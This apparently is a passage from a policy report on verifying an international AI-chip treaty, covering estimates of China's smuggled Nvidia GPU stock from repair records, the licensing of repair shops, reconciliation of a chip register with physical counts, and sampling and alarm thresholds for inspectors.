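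The formula also assumes a steady stock, but China's was growing. In July 2025, the H100 had been on the market for less than three years. Suppose every chip needs its first repair when it is between two and five years old, with each date equally likely. A third of chips would then need that repair between the ages of two and three. If the two firms repaired only H100s, their 8,400 repairs would imply about 25,000 chips of that age, but couldn't be used to estimate how many arrived in the previous two years. For the same reason, the 600,000 new H200s in Hong Kong would hardly appear in the repair figures before 2028.

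The chips' total computing power also depends on which models they are. If a third of the 16,800 to 42,000 chips were A100s and the rest H100s, they would amount to about 13,000 to 32,000 H100-equivalents.

An inspectorate could use this estimate to judge whether a declaration is plausible, but should not treat it as a quota. If China declared 2,000 H100s and A100s, 8,400 repairs a year would mean that the average chip was repaired about four times a year, which is hard to believe. If it declared 60,000, the inspectorate could not tell from the repair figures whether the true number was 40,000 or 150,000.

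### Repaired chips that nobody has listed

One operator may write off a chip that another finds worth repairing and using. Suppose the example site sold as scrap all 5,000 H100s it removed in a year, and repairers fixed half of them. If the site had closed the chips' register entries when it sold them, 2,500 working H100s would be missing from every register. Sales of scrap chips therefore need matching entries from seller and buyer, like any other sale.

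Repair counts can understate failures when shops rebuild boards with salvaged parts. The independent shops in Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) salvage valuable components from dead boards of export-controlled GPUs. A shop that uses parts of one dead accelerator to revive another records one repair, although two chips have failed. If every repair used up a second failed chip, 8,400 repairs would represent 16,800 failures, and the stock estimate would double. Under the package rule, the register would still list both chips.

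Some of the shops also modify cards to hold more memory than any model Nvidia sells. A register that took the memory size from the model name would list too little memory for these cards, so the shop should report the memory that software detects after the repair.

A processor can also arrive without its board. Gamers Nexus spoke to a buyer in the United States who stripped video cards and shipped the GPUs to Chinese companies. A customs list of board serial numbers would miss these processors.

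### Traces outside the vendor's files

Owners without vendor support still have to buy parts, find sellers and hire repairers, and each of these activities can leave a record.

| Trace | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Parts purchases | Orders for fans, power components or dead boards that fit one model | Some parts fit several models, and salvaged ones may leave no invoice |
| Advertisements | Models on offer, repair services and test equipment | Sellers exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chip |
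| Tenders | Buyer, model, quantity and price | A tender may fail, and private buyers rarely publish theirs |
| Rental offers | Hardware that is probably running | The offer may not say who owns the chips or where they are |
| Photographs and labels | The maker of a server, and sometimes its serial number | Somebody may have copied the label |

Tenders are probably the most reliable of these because they name a buyer. Reuters found tenders showing that China's government and military had bought banned Nvidia chips. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a university procurement result from October 21, 2026, that lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. An inspectorate could ask the university for both serial numbers. The article also gives a quoted price for an eight-chip server but warns that the quote does not confirm a sale.

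Advertisements can reveal many more chips than repairs do. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* describes pictures, published by the Financial Times, of boxed server racks with Supermicro and ASUS logos that sellers were promoting on Chinese social media. Both manufacturers denied knowing how their products got there, and Nvidia said it had no evidence of diversion. If the reported $1 billion had all been spent on eight-GPU B200 servers at 3 million yuan each, roughly the 2025 price traders gave Reuters, it would have bought about 19,000 chips. Few of those would have been old enough to need repair, so sales and repairs can reveal different parts of the stock.

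Investigators can sometimes trace hardware to its source without the vendor's help. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced one rack of Nvidia GB300s in a Chinese data center to the server maker Gigabyte. An inspectorate could then ask the manufacturer for its shipping records and follow the rack from buyer to buyer.

Company accounts are less useful for estimating chip stocks in China. Pan and colleagues report that many Chinese technology companies keep Nvidia hardware off their own books because they fear US sanctions. A company may therefore use thousands of chips that appear only in a smaller firm's accounts.

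### Whether to license independent repairers

An agreement that included China could require independent repairers to hold a license and report the chips they handle. When a chip has no vendor support, the repair shop may be the only outsider that examines it. The draft treaty bans unapproved salvage, so much of this work would need permission anyway, and a license could grant it on the condition that the shop files reports.

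Each report should give the processor package's identifier, the board serial number before and after the repair, the amount of memory, the customer, and the source of any salvaged parts. A shop that filed one list of arrivals and one of departures each week would submit 104 notices a year, which would take only about 130 hours even if each took as long as the NRC's form.

With serial numbers, the inspectorate could also make a better estimate of the stock by borrowing a method that biologists use to count fish. It would compare the chips repaired in one year with those repaired in the next:

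N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) ÷ m

n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of different chips repaired in the first and second years, and m is the number repaired in both. If shops repaired 8,400 chips each year and 700 were repaired in both years, the estimated stock would be about 100,800. The method doesn't require knowing the interval between repairs, but it assumes that a repaired chip is no more likely to fail than any other, which was not true of the machines in the BlueLM cluster. If repaired chips were twice as likely as others to come in for repair, m would be about 1,400 and the estimate would fall to half the true number.

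The main objection to licensing is that it could drive the trade out of sight. Although their work was legal in China, the people who spoke to Reuters would not give their names because they didn't want attention from either government. Their customers have more to lose, since a report could reveal that they have smuggled hardware. A customer who expects to lose a $10,000 chip will look for an unlicensed shop or hire a technician directly, and a repair that needs only a workbench is easy to hide.

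The shops can't hide completely, however, because new customers must be able to find them. The larger Shenzhen firm advertises its test room on social media, and a business that repairs hundreds of chips a month needs premises, parts and staff. Licensing would probably work well for firms of that size and badly for a technician who fixes five chips a month, but it would take 140 such technicians to repair as many chips as the two firms in the Reuters report.

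The inspectorate should therefore make it safer to report an unlisted chip than to hide it. During the 120 days that the draft allows for the first register, a shop could accept any chip, report it and return it to an owner who opened an account, and nobody would face punishment for how it reached China. The United States would have to promise not to use the reports for sanctions or smuggling cases. It might refuse, since it would be forgiving a trade it has spent years trying to stop. China could make the offer more credible by collecting the customers' names itself and giving the inspectorate only the chips' identifiers and locations.

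After the 120 days, a licensed shop should still accept unlisted chips but hold them until the owner registers them. Penalties should fall mainly on unlicensed repair and false reports. Licensed shops would also need an advantage over unlicensed ones, such as access to genuine parts and diagnostic software. The United States would first have to change the export rules that stop Nvidia from supplying these.

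The inspectorate could watch for work moving to unlicensed shops by comparing licensed shops' repair reports with the register. If licensed shops repaired 8,400 chips one year and 3,000 the next, and the register showed no jump in retirements and no new vendor support, inspectors should suspect that owners were taking their chips elsewhere.

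## Reconciling the register with a physical count

Repair figures, company accounts and warranty files can suggest that a declaration is wrong. To find out how wrong it is, inspectors have to count the chips and compare the total with the register.

### One quarter at the example site

Suppose that in a later quarter the example site starts with 102,000 H100s on its account, 100,000 installed and 2,000 spare, and that the inspectorate has accepted the operator's reason for holding so many spares. Over the next 90 days, according to the operator's reports, it receives 1,200 replacements, returns 1,150 faulty chips, destroys 30 under certificate and sells 4,000 working chips in 500 servers. The balance equation gives the number that should remain:

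102,000 + 1,200 − 1,150 − 30 − 4,000 = 98,020

The inspectors find 97,960 chips, 60 too few. They compare the serial numbers from the count with those in the register and trace each missing chip.

| Cause | Chips | Evidence | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped but not yet reported | 45 | Vendor's receipts list the same serial numbers | Add 45 returns |
| Receipts entered twice | 10 | Ten serial numbers appear twice in the register | Delete 10 receipts |
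| Unexplained | 5 | Last scan was in the spares room | None, chips marked "missing" |

The 45 were faulty chips that the vendor had received and kept before a clerk at the site filed the paperwork. The ten duplicates came from one crate of replacements, which staff scanned as new arrivals both at the loading dock and in the storeroom. Software should have rejected those entries without waiting for a count. With both errors corrected, the balance is:

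102,000 + 1,190 − 1,195 − 30 − 4,000 = 97,965

The next quarter should open with 97,965 chips, including the five marked "missing". In nuclear accounting, by contrast, the amount the operator counts becomes the opening stock for the next period, under the definitions in the IAEA's safeguards glossary, so an unexplained loss drops out of the main account. That is reasonable for powders and liquids, where most small gaps are measurement error. If a chip register followed the same rule, the five missing chips would drop out of the account after 90 days.

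### What totals would have missed

If the register had recorded only totals, inspectors would have seen 98,020 chips declared and 97,960 found. The operator could have blamed the whole gap on late paperwork and filed a correction of 60, which would have hidden the five chips that were actually missing.

A careful inspectorate could still have asked the vendor for its totals, 1,195 returns and 1,190 replacements, which would have explained 55 of the 60. But nobody would know which five chips were missing or where staff had last seen them, and an inspector who later found one at a secret site could not trace it to this site.

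### Freezing movements during the count

A chip that moves during a count may be counted twice or not at all. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which holds nuclear weapons material, deals with this by locking its accounting software. Staff can't enter any transactions for an area once its inventory is due to start, according to Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*.

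A data center would have to stop moving chips as well as stop updating the records. During a two-day freeze, about 27 of the example site's chips would fail and stay in their slots. If each failed chip took its whole server out of use, about 0.2% of the site would be idle by the end, and warm standbys could take over the most urgent work. Chips already with a carrier can't be frozen, so the operator should list their serial numbers before the count starts, and staff at the destination should scan them on arrival.

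Baker also suggests that inspectors check everything leaving a room they have not yet inspected, because staff could otherwise move hidden chips before the inspectors reach them. Baker would also make many inspections short-notice and randomly timed, and require sites to hold each chip for a minimum period before shipping it on. Without a holding period, a warehouse operator could always claim that the chips an inspector asked for left yesterday. The rule would suit brokers' warehouses, but it would delay repair depots, which need to ship replacements the next day.

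Inspectors should count the chips at sites that exchange them, and at those sites' repair depots, all on the same day, so that nobody can show them the same boxed spares twice under new labels. Nuclear inspectors in Canada have similarly verified stocks across the natural-uranium fuel cycle at nearly the same time. Timing matters less for running chips, because each chip can sign only with its own key and so can't be passed off as another.

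### Counting with software, seals and labels

The 97,960 chips fall into five groups:

| Group | Chips found | How inspectors check them |
|---|---|---|
| Installed, in 12,000 servers | 96,000 | Signed replies |
| Spares in 30 sealed crates | 1,440 | Seals, with a few crates opened |
| Loose spares | 320 | Labels, with a test in a server for some |
| Faulty chips on site | 130 | Labels and any seals over the heat sink |
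| With carriers or at depots | 70 | Scans at the other end |

The operator's software can list every powered chip within minutes, but the operator could edit that list. The inspectors should therefore collect signed replies by sending one request to each of the 12,000 servers.

A signed reply proves that the chip is running, but not that it is in the building. An operator could move a server to a secret site and relay the messages over a network. To test for this, inspectors could pick servers at random, have staff switch them off and check that each server's eight chips stop replying. If 1,000 chips in 125 complete servers were somewhere else, testing 285 of the 12,000 servers would give a 95% chance of catching at least one of the missing servers.

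People have to check everything else in person. Scanning 450 labels at two minutes each would take 15 hours, while checking 30 seals would take much less time. Los Alamos divides the work similarly. Outside one vault, staff confirm that every item is present and that any seal is intact. Unsealed items then go into a random draw for measurement, and the staff doing the work get a list of each selected item's location, identifier and seal number.

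### How many chips to check

Physical checks of installed chips are slow, so inspectors have to rely on samples. The IAEA's standard formula gives the number to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of chips on the list, D is the number missing, and β is the acceptable chance of finding none of the missing chips. The result is rounded up. A technical manual from the IAEA (1982) derives the formula from the probability of drawing no defective items. If inspectors check n of the N chips, each missing chip has a chance of about 1 − n/N of being left out of the sample. The chance that all D are left out is about (1 − n/N)^D, and setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

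For a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, β is 0.05. The next table assumes 100,000 chips, and its other columns use the three detection levels that the IAEA commonly chooses.

| Chips missing | Check for 95% | Check for 90% | Check for 50% | Check for 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 230 | 70 | 23 |
| 100 | 2,952 | 2,277 | 691 | 223 |
| 16 | 17,075 | 13,404 | 4,240 | 1,385 |
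| 5 | 45,072 | 36,905 | 12,945 | 4,365 |

The formula is a good approximation. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that an exact calculation never reduces the sample size by more than three in any case that matters for nuclear safeguards. Baker's formula, used earlier for the check of 230 chips, would require a sample of about 18,700 chips instead of 17,075 when 16 are missing, because it allows for drawing the same chip twice.

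A larger source of error is the assumption that inspectors recognize every bad chip they pick. If they recognized a substitute by its label only half the time, they would have to examine about 34,000 chips to have the same chance of finding one of 16 substitutes.

### The trouble with a 16-chip limit

For its most sensitive material, Los Alamos wants 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of items are defective. Because this standard is a percentage, the laboratory needs to check only 99 items whether the population is 15,000 or 10 million. In a register of 100,000 chips, however, 3% is 3,000 chips, and a sample of 99 would have less than a 2% chance of finding at least one of 16 missing chips.

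The draft treaty's threshold is a fixed number of chips, so the sample has to grow with the site. A random sample of 17,075 chips would be spread over about 9,700 of the site's 12,500 servers. Inspectors couldn't reduce this burden by choosing a few whole servers at random and checking them thoroughly. If the 16 missing chips came from two servers, inspectors would still have to visit about 9,700 servers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two.

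Making 17,075 checks could use up 19% of the site's computing time for the quarter if examining one chip put 100 out of use for a day, as Baker once assumed in a deliberately pessimistic case. Baker's estimate of the inspection burden looked manageable because it concerned much larger violations. Inspectors would need to examine about 580,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting that 10,000 were missing from a world stock of 2.5 billion, but about 335 million to detect that 16 were missing.

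Inspectors can accept a weaker check for small losses because small clusters are slow. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform the 10^24 operations of a banned training run. If inspectors checked a new random sample of 4,240 chips each quarter, they would have a 50% chance of finding at least one of the 16 in each check, and a 94% chance within a year. That would probably be soon enough to stop the run.

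A thousand H100s could finish the same run in about 12 days, so a quarterly sample may come far too late, even though it would easily detect a diversion of that size. Scher and Thiergart suggest continuous monitoring, with cameras on the chips and controls at the perimeter, if inspections are too infrequent to catch chips being moved and used. Daily requests for signed replies would also help. A sensible plan would use these measures to catch large diversions quickly and leave small ones to repeated sampling.

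Splitting a theft among several sites does not prevent a sample from detecting it, provided that inspectors check the same share of chips at every site. If one chip were missing from each of 16 equal sites, checking 17% of the chips at every site would still give a 95% chance of finding at least one loss. The IAEA manual demonstrates this with 1,500 kilograms of uranium spread over seven groups of items at a fuel plant. For three ways of dividing the theft, the chance of missing all of it stays between 4.3% and 4.9%, within the 5% the inspectors had planned for. But if the chip inspectors visited only one of the 16 sites and checked 17% of its chips, their chance of detecting the theft would fall to 17%.

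### Adding up small losses

Five missing chips are too few to form a covered cluster. Five a quarter would make 20 in a year, enough to exceed the treaty's threshold, and an inspectorate that judged each quarter separately might never react. The IAEA therefore keeps a cumulative total of unaccounted-for material over several periods, and chip inspectors could do the same with a simple rule:

raise an alarm if x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 16

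Each x is the number of chips that went missing without explanation in one of the last four quarters. If inspectors later find a missing chip, they subtract it from the quarter in which it went missing. They should not subtract anything when they find a chip that isn't on the register. The nuclear total lets gains cancel losses, which makes sense for uranium powder, but an H100 with an unlisted serial number does not account for a missing one and is a second problem.

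An alarm can be false, because honest staff also lose chips. Suppose an honest site has an average of two new unexplained losses per quarter, and that these losses occur independently. The next table compares four alarm levels for an inspectorate that tests 100 such sites every quarter. The last column assumes that one operator diverts three extra chips a quarter for a year.

| Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm per test | False alarms a year at 100 sites | Chance of catching the diversion by the end of the year |
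|---|---|---|---|
| 12 chips | 11% | 45 | 98% |
| 14 chips | 3.4% | 14 | 93% |
| 16 chips | 0.8% | 3 | 84% |
| 20 chips | 0.03% | 0.1 | 53% |

The IAEA generally sets its false-alarm probability at a small value such as 1%, and an alarm at 16 chips comes close to that. If each false alarm led to a two-day recount, the 100 sites would together spend about a week a year on unnecessary recounts, compared with three months with an alarm at 12. Testing each quarter separately, with an alarm at seven chips, would catch the same diversion only two times in three.

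The figure of two honest losses is a guess, and the test depends on it. If a hundred sites each lost two chips a quarter, they would lose 800 a year, enough for 50 clusters of 16, without any site looking unusual. An inspectorate should therefore use the alarm to decide where to investigate first, and never treat its threshold as a number of chips that operators are allowed to lose.

It should also add up losses by state, by owner and by the last company to hold each chip. If 20 sites each lost one chip at the same repair depot, none of the sites would raise an alarm, but the depot would be 20 chips short.

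### What gap is normal

The expected gap for countable items is zero, but organizations lose things. In 2007, the US Justice Department's inspector general reported that 160 of the FBI's laptops had been lost or stolen in 44 months. The bureau had more than 20,000 laptops, so roughly 0.2% were lost or stolen each year.

At that rate, the example site would lose nearly 200 chips a year. It should do much better, because agents carry laptops around, while an H100 is usually bolted into a server in a guarded building. Dangerous radioactive sources may be a better comparison. The United States tracks them by serial number and requires their owners to reconcile their lists every year. In a typical year, owners report a handful of losses out of tens of thousands of sources.

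Five chips a quarter is about 0.02% of the example site's stock per year, a tenth of the FBI's rate for laptops. An ordinary company would probably consider that rate excellent, but it is still too high to ignore under a 16-chip limit.

No public record gives a loss rate for AI chips. The Titan data from Ostrouchov and colleagues come closest to a chip register, but they have no category for missing GPUs. An inspectorate would have to learn the normal loss rate from its first few years of counts. Until then, it should compare sites with one another and treat boxed spares separately from installed chips, because the spares are much easier to steal.

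### From a correction to a special inspection

Most gaps between the register and the count will be clerical, so the inspectorate should check the paperwork first and investigate further only if the paperwork doesn't explain the gap. The time limits in this table are proposals.

| Step | When to use it | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction window | Any gap | Operator files late entries and fixes mistakes | 5 working days |
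| Document request | Some chips are still unexplained | Operator, vendor and carrier supply work orders, crate logs and camera recordings | 10 working days |
| Recount | Cumulative alarm, or documents that conflict | Inspectors freeze movements and count again without warning | 2 weeks |
| Special inspection | Recount confirms the alarm, or inspectors find signs of deception | Inspectors search places outside the routine inspection plan | A few days |

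The correction window is the easiest step to abuse, since an operator could account for a stolen chip by writing a false shipping record after the count. Each correction should therefore rest on evidence that comes from someone other than the operator and is dated before the count, such as the vendor's receipts for the 45 returned chips.

Inspectors should keep track of the corrections too. The example site reported 6,380 chip movements in the quarter and had 55 mistakes or omissions, equal to nearly 1% of that number. If the site needed as many corrections every quarter, a real loss would be easy to hide among them, and the inspectorate could reasonably insist on better scanning at the loading dock.

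The inspectorate would then request documents on the five unexplained chips. Crate logs or camera recordings might show that a technician had installed them without scanning them. If these records didn't explain the gap, the chips would stay on the account as missing, and the inspectorate would order a recount only if at least 11 others had gone missing in the previous three quarters. It should order a recount without first requesting documents if 16 chips went missing at once, or if an inspector found a dummy chip or an altered label.

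A special inspection is the hardest step to secure. Under the draft treaty, the executive council has to approve this kind of inspection, which the treaty calls a "challenge inspection". The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and its proactive decisions need consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues modeled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. That rule is safer because, in a council of two, both members would have to vote against an inspection to stop it.
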